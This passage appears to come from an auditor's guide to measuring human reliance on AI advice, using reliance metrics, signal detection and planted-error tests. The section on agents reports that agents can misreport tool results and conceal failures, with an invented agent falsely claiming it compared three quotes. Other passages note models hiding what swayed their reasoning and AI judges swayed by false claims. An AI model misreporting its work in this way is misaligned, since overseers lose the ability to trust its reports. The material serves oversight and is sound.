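| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
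| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" is possible in the dominance view, where over-reliance means that the person gave up her own answer for the AI's, whether or not that was a good idea.

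The choice of view can change the verdict on the same clerk. On the traditional view she relied on the AI appropriately in 168 of 200 cases, or 84%, which sounds respectable. But in 130 of those, she and the AI had both been right from the start. On the appropriateness view, she handled 38 of 60 disagreements correctly, or 63%. A dominance analysis would set the 30 decisions that the AI improved against the 12 that it spoiled. (It expresses the comparison with odds ratios instead of proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains.)

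An auditor who has only final decisions has to use the traditional view. If the auditor also has the decisions reviewers made before seeing the AI's advice, the appropriateness view is better for judging how well reviewers tell right advice from wrong. The dominance view is better for finding people the AI has harmed, such as the twelve customers who would have received the right decision if the clerk had never seen its advice.

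None of the views has a pass mark. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. The typical RAIR in such experiments is a poor standard for trained staff using a real system, so the organisation has to set its own target based on the harm errors cause.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

The clerk and the AI together got 84% of requests right, while the AI alone would have got 85%, which suggests that she should have followed its advice more often. But she got 12 requests wrong by accepting wrong advice and 10 by rejecting right advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction occurs in published experiments, and they propose a way to resolve it.

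They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. For the clerk, this is 70%. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers in every case and makes the best possible use of the available information. Suppose the only information available is the type of order.

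| Quantity | Meaning | Requests right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and always following oneself | 170 (85%) |
| Benchmark | The ideal decision-maker's result | 182 (91%) |
| Benchmark at her reliance level | The ideal decision-maker's result if forced to follow the AI in 70% of disagreements | 179 (89.5%) |
| Actual performance | The clerk's result | 168 (84%) |

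The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in all 36 disagreements about online orders and none of the 24 about shop purchases. This gives 34 right answers on the online orders and 18 on the shop purchases. Adding the 130 cases where the clerk and the AI were both right from the start brings the total to 182. To reach the clerk's reliance level, the ideal decision-maker would also have to follow the AI in six disagreements about shop purchases, which would lower the total by three on average.

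Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which here is 12 requests:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at her reliance level) ÷ gap = 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (benchmark at her reliance level − actual performance) ÷ gap = 11 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.92

The clerk relies on the AI slightly too much, but most of her loss comes from following it on the wrong requests. A general warning to trust the AI less would recover at most three requests, while telling her that it is bad at shop purchases could recover far more.

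Measuring losses in units of right answers, money or harm also avoids penalizing differences in reliance that don't matter. If the AI and the reviewer are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, a reliance level of 20% is as good as one of 80%.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments in this way. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from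 the people's answers. An auditor who gets a result like that should ask what the reviewer is meant to add. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

More recent work has found a similar problem with explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong. They corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

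The benchmark is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the auditor treats every case as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, and the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues use that figure as an upper limit and get a lower limit by sorting cases into a few groups. An auditor can use the case types from the reliability sample as the groups. The 91% benchmark is then a conservative estimate, because a clerk who reads the receipts has more information than the type of order.

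### Doctors working with a failing AI

Most of these experiments hold the AI's reliability constant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues lowered it step by step to find out whether doctors would notice, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were experienced doctors.

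Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

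Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This "cognitive forcing" is meant to make people think for themselves, and the researchers expected the second group to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In later blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but less accurate than the decide-first group had been on the same recordings before seeing the AI's recommendations. That group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the drop.

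The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants who made a mistake there ended up agreeing with it. This happened 42% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake without the AI, so recording a first decision before they see its recommendation helps separate their own errors from its influence.

Deciding first didn't help overall, and in the last block the group that did so was less accurate (52%) than the group that saw the AI first (65%). With 24 people in each group and ten recordings per block, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but a good reason not to assume that it works.

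After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed lower reliability. Although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral.

The participants may have doubted themselves instead. In the decide-first group, confidence in their first, unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made doctors question their own judgement, but they call this exploratory. The interpretation is plausible, because a doctor who starts to disagree with an AI more often, and isn't told who was right, can't tell which of them has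 got worse.

Real malfunctions may be subtler than this one, and in practice doctors have more information about the patient but less time. The blocks always came in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of falling reliability from fatigue or habit. The mismatched pictures could also have caused the results in the last block. The participants' experience did not affect the results.

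Other research is more encouraging about deciding first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance in experiments. An organisation that makes its reviewers decide first should therefore test whether this works for them, rather than count the extra step as proof of independent judgement.

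### Whether the pair beats either one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 studies, casts doubt on claims of synergy. It compares human-AI combinations with the better of the person and the AI alone, which remains the right comparison for any such claim. The systems in those studies are now old, so the size of the shortfall may not apply to current ones.

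It is also a demanding comparison, and later studies often use an easier one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 23. This is good evidence that the assistant helped the physicians, but showing that the physicians improved on the assistant would require comparing their diagnoses with the AI's own.

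The average benefit can also hide harm. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications alone, then again with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. It rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect. If the AI became less reliable, the same doctors could be less accurate with it than without it.

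Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The refund clerk easily meets the second, improving from 75% to 84% with the AI's help, but narrowly fails the first. Which standard matters depends on what the retailer could do instead. If the law requires a human decision, the retailer could reasonably compare her with an unaided clerk. If it could automate refunds entirely, it should compare her with the AI, and it might find that her review is worth keeping only for shop purchases.

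### Approximating the measures from ordinary logs

Most organisations log the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's final decision, but not what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's output. A high rate of agreement between recommendation and decision is therefore easy to misread. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list when they chose, so the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not of the AI's accuracy. The figure also can't show how much the list influenced their choices.

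If experts have established the right answers for a random sample of logged cases, the auditor can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each type of case without knowing the first decisions. The same sample shows whether reviewers improve on the AI. For yes-or-no decisions,

right answers gained by review = correct overrides − false overrides.

The clerk overrode the AI 18 times. Eight overrides were correct and ten were wrong, so her review reduced the number of right answers by two, from the AI's 170 to 168.

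RAIR and RSR require some knowledge of what reviewers would have decided unaided. One way to get it is to hide the AI's recommendation on a small random share of cases, while the system still records it. If reviewers never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, then

switch fraction ≈ (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement when hidden).

The clerk agreed with the AI on 70% of her 200 requests before she saw its advice and on 91% afterwards. The formula gives (0.91 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.70, which matches the switch fraction from the two-step test. The formula estimates RAIR when it is applied only to cases where the AI was right. For cases where the AI was wrong, it gives the share of correct first answers that the reviewer abandoned, and RSR is 1 minus that share.

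| | Agreement when hidden | Agreement when shown | Formula gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 130 of 170 = 76% | 160 of 170 = 94% | 0.75 | RAIR = 0.75 |
| AI wrong | 10 of 30 = 33% | 22 of 30 = 73% | 0.60 | RSR = 0.40 |

In practice, the recommendations will be hidden for one set of cases and shown for another, so the estimates will be less exact than this, and small samples can make them useless. Where unaided decisions might do harm, a second person should compare them with the hidden recommendations before the decisions take effect. Unaided decisions are easier to obtain from logs that predate the AI, but the cases and staff may have changed since then.

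Auditors can also use logs to check whether reliance changes when reliability does. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate on shop purchases from 10% to 30%, but clerks still override about 8% of its recommendations. They can't be catching most of the new errors, whatever they say about their trust in the system. Auditors should check this for each reviewer as well as for the team, because the team's average override rate can look reasonable when one reviewer is wary and another accepts everything.

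Measures of agreement work badly when the AI writes text, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain. A reviewer may keep a draft's structure, correct one fact and overlook another, so she has neither simply accepted nor rejected it. In a long conversation with a chatbot there may be no single moment of decision at all, and an early suggestion can shape everything she does later. For such cases they suggest measures that include:

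- the edit distance between the person's own draft and the final text, meaning how many changes turn one into the other, adjusted for length;
- which parts of the output the person kept;
- how often she opened the sources;
- how her use of the AI's suggestions changed over the conversation;
- whether she achieved what she set out to do, measured days or weeks later if necessary.

If the AI writes the first draft, an auditor can instead calculate the edit distance from that draft to the final text, but the result can mislead. Deleting "not" from a 200-word refusal letter changes only half a percent of its words but reverses the decision, while a reviewer who rewrites every sentence for style may still leave a wrong amount in place. The auditor should list the factual errors in a sample of drafts and count how many remain in the letters customers received.

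When the AI recommends a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a clerk would have refunded £40, the AI recommends £60 and she settles on £55, the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down.) Like the switch fraction, the weight measures how much the advice influenced her, not whether it helped. If the right refund was £40, the advice made her decision £15 worse.

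## Testing whether reviewers understand what they are shown

In the sample of 400 travel insurance claims, the AI made 12 errors. Suppose the claims handlers caught five and accepted the other seven. Unless a handler saw an error and let it pass, each of the seven got through because one of these conditions from Gaube and colleagues failed: availability (the fact that would have revealed the error never reached the handler's screen), detection (she didn't notice it) or interpretation (she drew the wrong conclusion from it). An auditor can test each condition separately.

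*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes audit questions for the AI Act's requirement on interpretation. These cover which aids overseers get, such as examples and counterexamples, and how the organisation trains them to read outputs. As with any checklist, auditors also need to test whether overseers understand the outputs.

### Whether the information was there

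The auditor rebuilds the handler's screen as it was when she decided the claim, including the AI's recommendation, any score or warning, and the documents she could open. The rebuilt screen must be the same size and run the software version used that day. Someone who knows the work but not the case then tries to decide the claim from that screen, in the time a proper check takes. If that person can't, the handler had no real chance of doing so either.

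*LAAF* lists what substantive review requires: evidence, information about uncertainty, citations and clear criteria. The list is useful for spotting gaps. A recommendation may cite "clause 7", but the citation is little use to the handler if she can't open the policy.

Suppose that in two of the seven missed errors, the customer had bought a policy extension, but the record was in a sales database that handlers can't open, so they couldn't see the deciding fact. The auditor should also rebuild some screens from claims the AI got right. If the deciding facts were missing from those screens too, the handlers have been accepting the AI's decisions without being able to check them, and have avoided mistakes on those claims only because the AI was right.

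### Whether the reviewer noticed it

For the other five, the auditor should start with the log. Suppose that in three of them the handler never opened the document that contradicted the AI. In the last two she opened it, but the auditor can't tell from the log whether she saw the relevant line.

To find out what handlers notice, the auditor can interrupt a handler in a test session right after a decision, blank the screen, and ask which facts decided the claim and where she found them. This works best with claims where the AI's summary got a fact wrong. If the summary gives the trip's end date as 14 June but the ticket shows 12 June, a handler who answers "14 June" has read the summary and not the ticket.

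People can finish a task without understanding much of it. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers did a coding task with or without AI help, then took a quiz on concepts they had used a few minutes earlier. Those with AI help scored 17% lower. The AI users who did well had asked the AI follow-up questions or requested explanations, so using AI doesn't inevitably lead to a poor score.

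Such a quiz tests memory as well as attention, so it should come within a minute and cover only facts relevant to the decision. Handlers who expect questions will read more carefully than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Whether she read it correctly

A handler who has noticed everything relevant may still misunderstand why the AI made its recommendation. The auditor can check by asking her what would have changed it. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim for a stolen camera, and she thinks this is because the customer went to the police three days late. The auditor changes the date of the police report in a test copy and runs the AI several times, because its answers can vary. If it still recommends refusal every time, and recommends payment only when the name on the receipt is changed to match the customer's, she had the wrong reason. The auditor repeats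 this test with twenty claims to produce a score.

The AI may have had two reasons that were each enough for its recommendation. No single change would then flip it, so reviewers have to be allowed to answer "nothing on its own." The changed file also has to make sense as a whole. If a new date contradicts something else in the file, the AI may react to the contradiction instead of the date.

### Asking reviewers where the AI will fail

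Another test is to have reviewers predict the AI's mistakes. This idea has a long history in research on explainable AI. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) quotes a definition from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which says explainable systems should convey their strengths and weaknesses and how they will behave in future. Someone who understands such a system should therefore be able to predict its behaviour. Faas and colleagues found that their workshop participants disliked checking every answer, and had a better experience when they looked for wrongly awarded points by thinking about what the AI was good and bad at.

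The quick test is to ask the handler for the AI's error rate on each type of claim. A stricter test uses individual claims from the reliability sample. The auditor shows the handler one claim that the AI got right and one that it got wrong, without the AI's recommendations, and asks which is which. If the recommendations were visible, a good handler could work out both claims herself and compare her answers with the AI's, so the test would measure her knowledge of insurance.

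A handler who guesses which claim in a pair the AI got wrong will be right about 50% of the time. One who knows only that the AI is bad at photographed receipts can do better, because eight of the 12 errors in the sample involved such receipts, against 32 of the 388 correct recommendations. If she picks the claim with the photographed receipt whenever only one of the pair has one, and otherwise guesses, she can expect to be right about 79% of the time, or on nine or ten of 12 pairs. Someone who guesses on every pair still gets nine or more right about 7% of the time, so the test is weak for one person. It works better for a team, since five handlers who guess can expect to get about 30 of 60 pairs right between them, compared with 47 or 48 for five who know about the receipts.

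Forecasters often use the Brier score instead. Each handler gives the probability that the AI is wrong on each claim, and her score is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. This works poorly when errors are rare. Someone who answers 3% for all 400 claims scores 0.029, while someone who knows the exact error rate for each kind of receipt scores 0.026. The difference is real but easy to lose in a small test.

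A handler can pass the test and still not act on what she knows, for example because the queue leaves no time to open photographs. A team that fails is worse off because it doesn't know where to focus.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain their decisions in a box on the form. This is much easier than testing their understanding, but a reviewer who followed the AI can give the same reasons as one who reached the conclusion independently.

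Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code and then recommended a policy. The analysis included four choices between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

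In the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's talking points when asked to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although they recalled most of their decisions accurately.

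Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong. They weren't necessarily hiding anything either, since someone who asks for a justification usually wants the argument, not its source, and a good argument may have persuaded the analysts. The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation. The agent's lean on that question shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069), though an exploratory analysis suggests that the leans on the earlier choices also influenced it. The main result is still enough to show auditors that a well-argued reason in the file doesn't prove the reviewer would have reached the same decision if the AI had recommended the opposite.

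Experience doesn't seem to fix the problem. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job were swayed as much as undergraduates. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it.

An auditor can use the same randomisation in a test environment, with 20 borderline claims that experts consider defensible either way. For each claim, each handler sees a recommendation to pay or to refuse, chosen at random, with an honest argument for it. If handlers refuse 75% of the claims when the AI recommends refusal and 30% when it recommends payment, the recommendation moves their decisions by 45 percentage points, regardless of the reasons they write down. Those written reasons are still of some use. A reason that cites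 a document the handler never opened, according to the log, is itself an audit finding, and a reason that includes a fact missing from the AI's output is a sign of independent work.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Vendors often answer doubts about understanding by adding an explanation to each output. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 people had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely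 changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

The result was quite different with questions from the American law-school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
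| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations raised both key figures, and only the group that saw the explanations beat the AI's own 60%. That group still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

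The results probably differed because a law-school question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can check each step against the text and find the one that doesn't hold, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. The experiments don't prove this, because the groups were small and the AI models also differed (Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 the law questions). *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier research that fits this explanation. In that research, people were largely sensitive to whether a language model's answers were consistent and less so to whether they were correct, so a consistent but wrong explanation can get past a reader who has nothing to check it against.

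In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's probability for each option got 60.5% right. A simple rule that took the AI's choice when its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have got 69.5% right from the same answers. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards, so its score may be slightly inflated. Still, people were shown useful information and didn't get its full benefit, so the problem was how they interpreted it.

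Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 crowd workers decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. They returned to the documents when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, so a bad explanation that seems fine may go unchecked. Participants who trusted the AI more also relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

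Professionals may be no better protected. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a second-hand account on a company blog, describes how 228 experienced evaluators judged entries to an MIT innovation challenge. In this account, written rationales made the AI's recommendations more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

An explanation may also leave out what produced the output. In an older study, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. The models' written reasoning often left out what had swayed the answer, as The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports. This is another reason to use the test with the altered claim file, which depends on what the AI does when a fact changes rather than on how it explains itself.

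On this evidence, an insurer shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until it has compared handlers with and without them on the same claims. If explanations increase agreement equally for right and wrong recommendations, they aren't helping handlers tell the two apart.

### Agents and their own summaries

All of this gets harder when the AI is an agent, because its record of a single job may run to hundreds of steps. Reading 400 steps at five seconds each takes 33 minutes, so most reviewers will instead read the agent's own summary at the end.

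Mitchell and colleagues collect research on how reviewers can misunderstand what an agent did. Agents can misreport what a tool returned, give reasons that don't match what drove their actions, and write reports that conceal failures. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Reviewers may be unable to answer some simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan.

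Delegating more of the job seems to make this worse. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. A manager who counted only finished tasks would have preferred the people who delegated more, despite their greater risk of invalid solutions. The sample is small, and participants chose how much to delegate.

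Suppose an insurer's agent collects three repair quotes for a damaged suitcase and reports that it compared all three and chose the cheapest, but the third file had failed to open. The summary is coherent and the chosen quote is genuine, so neither would lead a reviewer to the unopened file. She needs a source the agent did not write, such as a log kept by the software that carries out its actions, the quotes themselves, or the payment system's record. Mitchell and colleagues likewise write that a human in the loop is a solution only if she "can independently see into the loop".

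An independent source can be shorter than 400 lines. An ordinary program can go through the log and list the files the agent opened, the records it changed, the messages it sent and the steps that failed. The list won't show whether the agent's reasoning was sound, but it will be free of any mistakes in the agent's own account of what it did.

To test how much reviewers depend on the summary, the auditor asks them factual questions about some finished runs. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives a good starting set for data analysis: which methods the agent used, which files it accessed, and whether the results can be reproduced. Half the reviewers get the runs as usual, and half get them without the summary. If the second group can't answer, the insurer has no usable source of information apart from the agent. If both groups can,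 the auditor should check which version the first group gave for runs where the summary and log disagree.

The necessary records are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research. The developers of 83% had released the code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run. These are public research projects, and companies may keep better logs internally. Even so, an auditor should ask to see a complete trace before assuming one exists. Ding and colleagues also point out that an agent's criticism of its own work isn't an independent check.

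Some organisations have a second AI check the first, which can help with long records, but the second AI is less independent than it looks if it starts from the first one's claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim given to an AI judge beforehand can change its verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore claims it was given beforehand can also make it disregard helpful corrections. The auditor can have the second AI check the same runs with and without the first AI's summary, and count how many verdicts improve and how many get worse.

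## Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

The claims handlers caught five of the 12 errors (42%) in the sample of 400 travel insurance claims. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 68%, so the handlers could be poor reviewers or fairly good ones. At an error rate of 3%, experts would have to decide over 3,300 claims to find 100 errors. The insurer could test the handlers more quickly by putting known wrong outputs into their queue and counting how many they catch. The "mystery shopping" that the ICO suggests is based on the same idea.

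### Designing the test

The test has six steps:

1. Choose realistic errors.
2. Decide how often they appear.
3. Keep reviewers from knowing when they appear.
4. Make sure no planted error can take effect.
5. Score the decisions.
6. Debrief the reviewers.

The AI's own record is the best source of realistic errors. Eight of the 12 errors in the sample involved photographed receipts, so about two-thirds of the planted errors should too. The auditor copies the pattern of a real error, such as a misread date, into a different claim.

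Some planted errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. It reports that creating good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how one paper's main measure was calculated. For a claims handler, the equivalent might be a summary that leaves out the policy's exclusion for unattended luggage.

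The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, used subtle, clear and blatant errors of four types. It put no more than four errors in any copy of a paper, and included a clean copy to count false alarms. The auditor should report results for each level separately, because an average would hide a case where handlers catch every blatant error and no subtle ones. The levels are rough, because a "subtle" error of one type may be harder to find than a subtle error of another.

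Before the test, an expert who doesn't know what the auditor changed should review each altered claim on the handler's screen to confirm that a proper check can reveal the error.

Planted errors should keep the error rate close to what handlers normally see. If the AI gets 3% of claims wrong and the auditor plants one error in every 100 claims, handlers will see errors in about 4%. Ten handlers who each decide 60 claims a day will see six planted errors a day between them, so it will take 17 working days to test 100 planted errors. A separate test session is faster but needs a higher share of errors. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, for example, the AI's advice on chest X-rays was wrong in six of 24 cases, two in each block of eight. The participants didn't know how many recommendations were wrong or which ones.

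Auditors should randomly choose which handler gets which error and when, so that handlers can't guess the timing. Planted claims should have ordinary reference numbers and arrive by the usual route. Supervisors shouldn't know the timing either, since they might drop hints. Each handler should get different errors, because colleagues may tell each other about the ones they find.

The auditor should use invented customers or altered copies of settled claims, so that no customer's money depends on a planted claim. The software has to intercept the handler's decision before it triggers a payment or a letter. The auditor can check this by having someone approve a planted error on purpose. Someone outside the team should keep a list of all planted claims and be able to withdraw them immediately. After the test, the insurer should remove the planted claims from its performance figures and from any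 data it uses to retrain the AI.

The auditor needs to set the scoring rules beforehand. A claims handler who rejects a recommendation for an unrelated reason hasn't caught the planted error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, scored their reading of an image separately from their plan for the patient, because one can be right when the other is wrong. A handler who spots a problem and holds the claim while she asks a colleague should get credit for catching it.

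The auditor also needs the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that a handler overrides. Measuring it requires outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, such as the 388 correct recommendations in the reliability sample. If the auditor assumed that every claim without a planted error was correct, she would record a false override whenever a handler caught one of the AI's natural errors.

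Even a low false override rate matters, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. If the AI gets 3% of claims wrong, a handler who catches 80% of its errors but overrides 3% of its correct recommendations will spoil more decisions than she corrects.

In the debrief, the auditor shows each handler the errors she missed and asks what she saw, to help establish whether she overlooked the deciding fact or misread it. The debrief should wait until the test is over. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, feedback after every decision is associated with a greater reluctance to report them.

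### Separating poor detection from reluctance to act

A reviewer with a low detection rate may be unable to see errors, or may see them and rarely act. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false override rate,

sensitivity d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2.

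The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some suspicion about every output, and more on average about wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones, and is zero if she can't tell them apart at all. The criterion is how much suspicion she needs before she overrides. A positive value means she is reluctant to override, and a negative value means she overrides readily.

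These four invented handlers have only two detection rates between them, but quite different problems.

| Handler | Detection rate | False override rate | d' | c | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.60 | Can hardly tell wrong outputs from right ones |
| B | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 | Can tell them apart fairly well, but rarely overrides |
| C | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 | Catches most errors by overriding a great deal |
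| D | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 | Catches most errors and leaves most right outputs alone |

Handler A probably needs better information or training. Handler B may have a reason to hold back, such as a daily target or a long form to complete for every override.

The theory assumes that Handler B considers every claim, but she may be skipping some, which could also explain her scores. A handler who reads only three claims in ten, and judges those perfectly, will also catch 30% of errors with almost no false overrides. Encouraging such a handler to speak up won't help, because she isn't timid. The auditor can identify her from the log, which should show that she never opened the documents for the other seven claims.

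If a handler catches every planted error or makes no false overrides, *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people use AI at work, avoids this by adding a half to each count:

H = (errors caught + 0.5) ÷ (errors planted + 1).

The same correction applies to *F*. A handler who catches ten errors out of ten and overrides none of 90 right outputs has corrected rates of 95.5% and 0.5%, and a d' of about 4.2. Caruso and colleagues instead replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where *N* is the number of cases. Their method also gives a d' of about 4.2.

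The best criterion isn't zero. It depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula, which reduces to this if the auditor counts only the costs of mistakes:

β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error).

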